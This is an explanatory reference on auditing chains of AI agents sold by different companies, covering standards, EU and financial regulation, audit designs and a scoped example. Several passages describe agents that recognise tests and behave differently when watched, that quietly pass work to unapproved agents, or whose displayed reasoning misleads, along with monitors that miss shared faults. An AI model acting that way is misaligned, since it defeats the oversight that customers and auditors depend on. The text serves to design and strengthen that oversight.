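To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from December 2023, a company must satisfy an outside certifier that it manages AI in an orderly way, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. Zeltser contrasts it with AIUC-1, which concerns the agent itself.

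Suppliers are in scope. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, Annex A.10.2 requires a company to define how responsibilities are divided between itself and the outside parties involved in an AI system's life cycle, including model developers, data providers and platform vendors. Clause 8.1 requires it to control processes and services that others provide. Elevate Consult takes this to mean that A remains responsible for decisions it delegates and must act if a supplier's model behaves unpredictably.

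As in the AICPA's cybersecurity examination, A's responsibility for B doesn't give A's certifier access to B. The certifier might see a signed contract, a completed supplier assessment and minutes of an annual review, and reasonably conclude that A manages B well, even if B's agent is approving one bad pump supplier in ten.

### Written agreements under the EU AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a "high-risk" AI system and any other company that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that release components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

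The Act defines high-risk systems by their use. Software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether a person can have a loan is normally high-risk. Buying pumps is not a listed high-risk use, so A would not need this kind of agreement with B. A would probably need one if it also sold a recruitment agent that called B's agent to check applicants' qualifications. If the manufacturer turned A's purchasing agent into a tool for ranking applicants, Article 25 could make the manufacturer the legal provider, with all of a provider's duties.

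A could use the agreement to learn which model B runs or to arrange joint tests, but the purpose of the access is to let A comply with the Act. The paragraph gives no matching right to the manufacturer or to an independent auditor. A must also record third parties' tools in its technical documentation where relevant, but it keeps that documentation for the authorities and need not give it to customers. Outsiders do not necessarily check A's work either, because providers of most high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment assess their own compliance.

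Agent C is harder to fit into these requirements. C's operator supplies B and has no dealings with A, so it is unclear who would have to sign an agreement with whom. B's agent can also find C in seconds, while the two companies' lawyers usually need longer to agree on a contract. Standard terms that an agent could accept automatically might solve part of this problem, if they included the necessary access rights.

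The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Any company relying on Article 25 should check which date applies to its system.

### DORA and subcontractors

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It is the strictest of these rules on access to suppliers. Suppose a bank, instead of the manufacturer, hires A's agent to approve payments, and A's agent calls B's to vet the recipients. If approving payments is a "critical or important function", meaning roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank or its compliance with the law, the following rules apply:

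- The contract must state whether A may subcontract the service, and on what conditions.
- The bank must have rights to inspect and audit A, and A's contract with B must give the bank and its supervisors the same rights over B.
- A must warn the bank before making material changes to its subcontracting, early enough for the bank to assess the risk and object.
- The bank must keep a register of its technology suppliers, including the subcontractors on which the service really depends.

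Most of the detail on subcontracting comes from a separate regulation, in force since July 2025. Together, the rules cover disclosure and access and allow the bank to test. In place of some of its own inspections, the bank can share an audit with other customers, or use a report such as SOC 2 if it has checked that the report covers the right systems and controls.

A payment agent that picks partners at run time would have trouble meeting these conditions. A can't warn the bank about C if A learns of C only after the payment. A bank that uses agents for critical work would therefore probably insist on a fixed list of partners. However, DORA may not cover C, because it defines the technology services it covers as those provided "on an ongoing basis", and C's operator could argue that answering a single request is not an ongoing service.

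DORA also does not require the bank to follow the subcontracting chain all the way down in every case. An earlier draft of the subcontracting rules included an article on monitoring the whole chain, but the European Commission had it removed in 2025 on the grounds that it exceeded what the law authorised.

DORA also has a different purpose from alignment assurance. It aims to keep financial companies running through technical failures and attacks. An inspector might find that B's service had excellent backups and no outages all year. Those findings would satisfy much of DORA's purpose but reveal little about whether B's agent tends to approve recipients it should reject.

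### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, comes closest to recommending the missing test. It advises companies to test agents both individually and together. It also recommends limiting what agents can access, keeping people accountable for them, and agreeing on responsibilities with outside suppliers. The framework is voluntary. It creates no right to enter B's premises, and following it would not give A a certificate to show the manufacturer.

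Joint testing is also easier to recommend to a company that runs all of its own agents. A would need B to provide a test connection and perhaps explain odd results. B has many customers and might reasonably refuse to do this for each of them.

Pooled audits, in which several customers share one examination of a supplier, would make that easier for B. The FSB's June 2026 consultation report on AI in finance lists them as an option, along with access rights, certifications and other outside attestations. The report's practices are also voluntary. In its response, AIUC proposed that the industry develop pooled assurance and consistent notices of changes at the provider level, while each bank still examines its own use of the agent. B could then have one thorough examination a year instead of fifty requests for a test connection, though each customer would still have to check how its own agent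 uses B's answers.

AIUC also disagreed with the FSB's consultation report, which refers in several places to logging a model's reasoning. AIUC argued that the displayed reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision, and preferred records of what the agent read, which tools it called, whose permissions it used and what happened next. These records would probably suit partner agents better, because B could show that its agent searched the American and European lists at 10:42 without revealing the private instructions that make its service worth buying.

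## How should an auditor set the scope for an agent chain?

An auditor should choose a separate treatment for each supplier in the chain, because suppliers differ in the access they will give and the harm they could do. In the purchasing case, an ordinary carve-out suits cloud host H, but Partner B's vetting agent needs a carve-out with carefully written assumptions, tests of the joined agents, and a block on calls to unapproved agents.

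### Five designs

The table compares five ways to deal with B when an auditor examines provider A.

| Design | Access needed | What the opinion could say | What stays unknown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion by contract | B's records, staff, instructions and test systems | Controls at both A and B worked | How M trained its model, unless M joins | Highest; B must host an audit for every customer that asks |
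| Carve-out with agent-specific CSOCs and a matching report on B | A's records; B's own auditor needs B's | A's controls worked, provided that B's did | How the two agents behave together | Moderate; one report on B serves all its customers |
| Named partners and versions only | A's settings and call logs | Orders that used the named agents met the objectives | Whether B's agent passed work on | Low for the audit, but some suppliers go unvetted |
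| End-to-end tests | A's ordinary account with B | The joined agents made few errors on cases like those tested | How B's agent reaches its answers, and what else it does | Low per test, but every new version needs more tests |
| Reliance on B's auditor | The other auditor's cooperation | One conclusion about A and B together | Whatever B's auditor missed | High; A's auditor must supervise or check another firm |

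Full inclusion provides the most evidence if B's contract gives the auditor access. The contract must also require B to obtain the same access from any company it uses, or the audit can't cover those companies. B may object that the auditor would see the private instructions that make its service valuable. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an arrangement from other fields, in which only part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This protects B's secrets, but the audit still takes B's time, so full inclusion is most realistic when A is one of B's largest customers.

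Under the second design, A's auditor does not examine B, and B's own auditor tests the controls that A has listed as CSOCs. Ordinary CSOCs cover things such as locks and passwords, so B could satisfy all of them while its agent approved everybody. A can address this by writing CSOCs about what the agent does. For example, A might assume that B's agent reports a failed search as failed. B's auditor can test that by disconnecting the company register and reading the agent's answer. A and B need to agree on the list before B's audit starts, because B's auditor will test only what B has put in its own report.

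The third design limits the opinion to named agents and versions, and A's software blocks calls to any others. This restricts one of the attractions of agents, their ability to find a specialist in the middle of a job. The loss is probably smaller than it seems, because A can add a partner after testing it, and an employee can handle the few suppliers that no listed partner can vet. The more serious weakness is that A cannot stop B's agent from consulting agent C.

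The auditor can run end-to-end tests using only the service A already buys from B. To measure how often B's agent misses a company under sanctions, the auditor must count only the sanctioned companies in the test set. Suppose the set contains 150 sanctioned companies and 150 clean ones, and B's agent gets all 300 right. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the agent catches at least 98% of sanctioned companies like those tested. The clean companies show whether the agent simply rejects everyone. If B uses nine versions in a year, testing each one takes 2,700 checks in total, which would cost €13,500 at an invented price of €5 each.

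B's agent might recognise the tests, or B might take extra care with an account it knows an auditor is using. The auditor can make both harder by sending the tests through A's ordinary account, mixed with real requests, but cannot rule either out.

### Relying on another auditor

Auditors of company groups face a similar problem when different firms audit the subsidiaries and one firm must give an opinion on the whole group's accounts. Under IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), the other firms join the group auditor's team as "component auditors". The group auditor directs and supervises them, considers their competence and independence, reviews their work and remains responsible for the opinion. If it has serious concerns about a component auditor, it must gather the evidence without that firm. The final report may not mention component auditors unless the law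 requires it.

Under the standard, the group auditor also plans the work on each component around a lower error threshold than the group's, because errors that are too small to matter individually could be serious together. An auditor of an agent chain could do the same. If the manufacturer can tolerate one wrong order in 100, the auditor might allow one in 200 for A's agent and one in 200 for B's.

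American rules alternatively let the two firms divide responsibility. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1206*, the lead auditor names the other firm, states how much of the company that firm audited (as a share of assets, for instance), and relies on its report for that part. The lead auditor must still make sure someone tests how the parts combine, including transactions between them. If it cannot rely on the other firm, it has to do the work itself, qualify or disclaim its opinion, or withdraw.

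The main objection to copying either approach is that B is not A's subsidiary. Under ISA 600, the group's managers should agree to give the auditor access to people and records throughout the group. A's managers cannot promise that for B, and B's auditor has no reason to take instructions from A's auditor. Divided responsibility fits better because each firm answers for its own part. A's auditor could state that B's agent made all 9,400 vetting decisions in the period, that another named firm examined B, and that A's auditor tested the messages between the two agents.

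Sustainability reporting may be a closer precedent, because a company's value chain includes suppliers it does not control. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) has separate sections on value-chain components and on using another practitioner's work.

Supervising another firm also takes time. ICAEW's *Group auditing nine key changes for auditors* quotes Peter Beard of GenFinance AI, who describes the demands of consolidation and risk assessment as "more labour-intensive than ever". Accountants have years of experience with group audits, inclusive reports and carve-outs, but nobody appears to have published a trial of any of the five designs on agents sold by different companies.

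### Grading independence and evidence

A's auditor may have no financial tie to B and still be a poor check on B's agent, for example if the auditor's testing agent runs on the same model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. The paper uses "substrate" to mean the technical parts a system depends on, such as its model, tools, safeguards and host.

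| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Evidence: who could falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, instructions, tools and host | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or host, with a different model version | The operator, host or provider |
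| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud host | A provider that invents a record before logging it |
| 3 | A firm that a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays | No trained component | Somebody who breaks the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A regulator's own auditor would therefore score 0 if it used the agent's model and trusted the agent's account of itself.

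The protocol has seven steps, starting with the auditor's inventory of the agents, the chain along which they delegate work, their tools, their access rights, their memory and the systems they act on. A third party can compare this inventory with records such as the network gateway's settings. In the purchasing case, those settings could show that B's agent can reach C, even if nobody at A has heard of C. The auditor then records who pays and instructs each party, what technology they share, and where each piece of evidence came from. Once the agent's behaviour has been tested, a named person, never an AI system, decides on the opinion and reports it with the three grades.

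If a company will not disclose its technology, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1. The disclosure has to describe what is running, because a version label can mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a safeguard package that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off.

Secure evidence can also be incomplete. Certisyn, a company that checks public web pages, had to exclude 82 addresses from one analysis because its software might have read only part of each page. Nobody had tampered with those records. The protocol therefore requires the auditor to state whether each observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out. It does not count unknown scope as coverage. If B's log omits the requests that B's agent passed to C, protecting the log better will not reveal them.

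Ghanem and Al-Bander analyze an agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery records. In one arrangement, an internal audit team checks it with a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's ordinary logs. They calculate that this audit catches and reports 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed in two of four classes, and none in the other two, one of which is an operator rewriting the log. In another arrangement, an outside firm uses a different developer's model, fixed matching rules and tamper-evident records, and catches at least 77.3% in every class.

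These numbers come from assumptions, not observed audits. One assumption is that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause that the auditor shares with the agent. Within the ranges tested, the 5.9% figure varied from 2.0% to 15.7%, and a less generous assumption about the outside firm lowered its 77.3% figure to 45.8%.

The overall grade can also mislead. An internal team with a different model and tamper-evident records gets an overall grade of only 1, but in the same calculations it does better in its worst class of fault (51.6%) than an audit that scores 2 on every scale does in its own worst class (45.8%). A customer should therefore ask for all three grades.

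So far, one outsider, Taiko Toeda, has replicated the calculations and shown that some estimates of shared failure are upper limits. Certisyn has used the grades to assess its own records. Nobody has measured whether higher-scoring audits find more faults in real agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to study this by planting faults in test agents.

### What the Carnegie Mellon framework takes from accounting

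*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, which a team at Carnegie Mellon University released in January 2026, focuses more on how to examine a system and report the findings. It borrows from accounting the idea that assurance covers both a result and the processes behind it. Its report template is much like an auditor's report. The template states the purpose and date of the review, the people interviewed and the documents read. It separates the organisation's responsibilities from the reviewer's, then gives an opinion and the basis for it.

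The wording of its four ratings draws on financial auditing too:

1. The reviewers had inadequate access.
2. They had access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline but not best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The stage with the lowest rating sets the rating for the whole system. If the reviewers of a purchasing chain could not see how B tested its agent, the whole chain would get a 1. A carve-out would avoid this by limiting the review to A's own system, but the template does not provide for one. The framework's rule makes missing evidence hard to overlook, but it gives a chain where one company refused access the same rating as a chain where every company did.

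The team tried the framework on two tools, neither of which was an agent chain. The first was a tool for tagging business documents, which its owner had already retired, and the second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. The team interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second but collected no data on how well either tool performed, so the trials mainly tested the questions about process.

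Six experts also commented on the framework after a short presentation. Most found it sound, and three suggested changes for companies that use other firms' models, such as a separate role for "integrators". One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. PwC, an accounting firm that could gain from a market in such reviews, sponsors the centre that helped to fund the work.

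### A scope for the purchasing case

The choices and wording below are this reference's own illustration, and no standard-setter or auditor has approved them. They assume a type 2 report on A covering six months. ISAE 3402 covers only controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, but according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, it also offers some guidance for reporting on other controls under ISAE 3000. A's auditor would work under ISAE 3000 and borrow the structure of an ISAE 3402 report.

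| Party | Classification | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host H | Subservice organisation | Carve-out, supported by H's SOC 2 report |
| Lab M | Subservice organisation | Carve-out of M's own controls; tests of A's agent cover how the model behaves there |
| Partner B | Subservice organisation | Carve-out with agent-specific CSOCs and a matching report, plus end-to-end tests of each version |
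| Agent C | Outside the service | Blocked |

For H, an ordinary carve-out is enough, because inclusion would add little to H's own report.

Although M's model influences every order, including M is probably impractical because M is unlikely to open its training records for one purchasing service. A therefore relies on M's SOC 2 report and on tests of its own agent, which it repeats whenever the model changes. The assurance report has to state that M's training was not examined.

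Including B in the audit would be better if B agreed, but this example assumes that B will pay for one report for all its customers rather than host a separate audit for each. A carve-out alone would leave the agent's conduct untested, so A also runs 300 known cases before it accepts a new version, and the auditor repeats the test with cases that neither company has seen. If B refused to commission a report, A should ask for inclusion limited to the three controls below. If B refused that too, A should find another partner or stop promising that its orders avoid companies under sanctions.

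C is excluded because no auditor could examine it in advance. When B has no records for a country, its agent answers "not checked" and an employee takes over. A's agent also sends B only a company's registered name and number, so B's agent cannot reveal how urgently the manufacturer needs a pump.

The scope statement could read:

> The auditor examined provider A's controls over its purchasing agent from 1 January to 30 June. A's objectives are that the agent places no order with a company on the American or European sanctions lists and no order above the customer's limit. Host H runs the agent's computers, lab M supplies its model and partner B vets suppliers. The description and the examination include A's monitoring of H, M and B but exclude those three organizations' own control objectives and controls. The auditor sent 300 test cases through A's agent to each version of B's agent that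 A approved. These tests show what B's agent answered, but not how it reached its answers or what else it did. The opinion covers only orders for which an approved version of B's agent vetted the supplier. A can meet its objectives only if B and the customer also carry out the controls listed below, which the auditor did not test.

A would list three CSOCs for B:

1. B tells A at least ten working days before it changes the vetting agent's model, instructions or tools, and keeps the approved version available until A accepts the new one.
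2. B's software stops the vetting agent from sending A's requests, or anything in them, to another company's agent.
3. B's agent searches sanctions lists no more than 24 hours old. With each verdict, it returns the names and dates of the lists and its own version, and it answers "not checked" if any search fails.

B's auditor could test the first by comparing B's release records with its notices to A, the second by trying to make the agent call an outside service, and the third by disconnecting a list.

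A would also list three CUECs for the manufacturer:

1. The customer records in A's settings every country whose sanctions it must follow, and updates the record within two working days of a change.
2. The customer has its bank refuse any payment by the agent above the agreed limit, and gives the agent no other means of payment.
3. A named employee searches the official lists for every supplier marked "not checked" before releasing the order.

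Some providers might use the third to hand the whole job back to the customer. Here the burden is small. If A vets 2,000 suppliers a year for the manufacturer and B lacks records for 1% of them, the employee has 20 to check each year. A should report the actual number, because a rise would mean that B was doing less of the work.

Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, this examination would get an overall grade of 1 at most if the auditor relied on A's and B's ordinary logs, which the companies could alter. The protocol's provisional minimum for high-risk uses is 2 on every scale. A and B could raise the evidence grade to 2 by signing their records and having an outside party keep a fingerprint of the log.

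### When B changes its model or calls another agent

If B gives notice of a new model, A keeps using the old version while it runs the 300 cases on the new one, and approves the change only if the results meet a standard it set beforehand. The auditor checks that A followed this procedure each time. Under ISAE 3402, the description in a type 2 report should include relevant changes during the period, so the manufacturer can see which versions handled its orders.

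B might also change the model without telling anyone. To catch this, A could send B 20 known cases a day. If the new version gets one case in ten wrong, A has an 88% chance of seeing an error on the first day. If it gets one in 100 wrong, A would need about 15 days for a 95% chance. When A discovers an unannounced change, it should hold new orders until it has tested the new version, and exclude orders since the change from the opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar mix of occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring in between.

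A should respond more strictly to an unlisted agent. Its software should reject any verdict that names one or lacks the required details. If A learns later that B's agent consulted C, it should tell the affected customers, repeat the checks and describe the incident in its report. The auditor's opinion does not cover orders that relied on C.

The opinion on the remaining orders can stand if B can identify every request that went to C. If B cannot, the auditor does not know which orders the report covers. Under paragraph 55 of ISAE 3402, an auditor who cannot obtain sufficient appropriate evidence must modify the opinion. The auditor must also ask A about important events between the end of the period and the date of the report, and disclose them if A does not. That duty ends at signing, so the manufacturer's contract should require A to report later incidents.

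B's agent could consult C and still return a normal verdict, so A may never find out. The only real protection is for B's auditor to test the block at B, so A should not accept a report on B that leaves out the second CSOC.

### Which alignment claim the report could support

A clean report could support the claim that, from January to June, A's purchasing agent respected the manufacturer's limits on spending and sanctioned suppliers when it worked with approved versions of B's agent, provided that B and the manufacturer carried out the listed controls. B's matching report would supply evidence that B carried out its controls, and the manufacturer would have to check its own.

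| Broader claim | Why the report would not support it |
|---|---|
| The chain buys the best pumps for the manufacturer | The objectives cover two limits and not the quality of the choice |
| B's agent never favours one pump maker | The tests cover sanctions and no other grounds for a verdict |
| Both agents behave the same when unobserved | Disguised tests give some evidence, but an agent may still recognise them |
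| M's model has no hidden tendency | Nobody examined its training or its internals |
| No order goes to a company that a sanctioned person secretly owns | The CSOCs require a search for names and not an investigation of owners |

The manufacturer could ask A to add an objective on favouritism, which the auditor could test without more access to B. The auditor would send B's agent pairs of invented pump makers that differ only in how flattering their websites are, and compare the verdicts. A test with 200 pairs would probably reveal a strong preference for flattering websites, but it would not reveal whether the agent favours a real company because that company pays B a commission. An auditor would have to read B's contracts to look for that.
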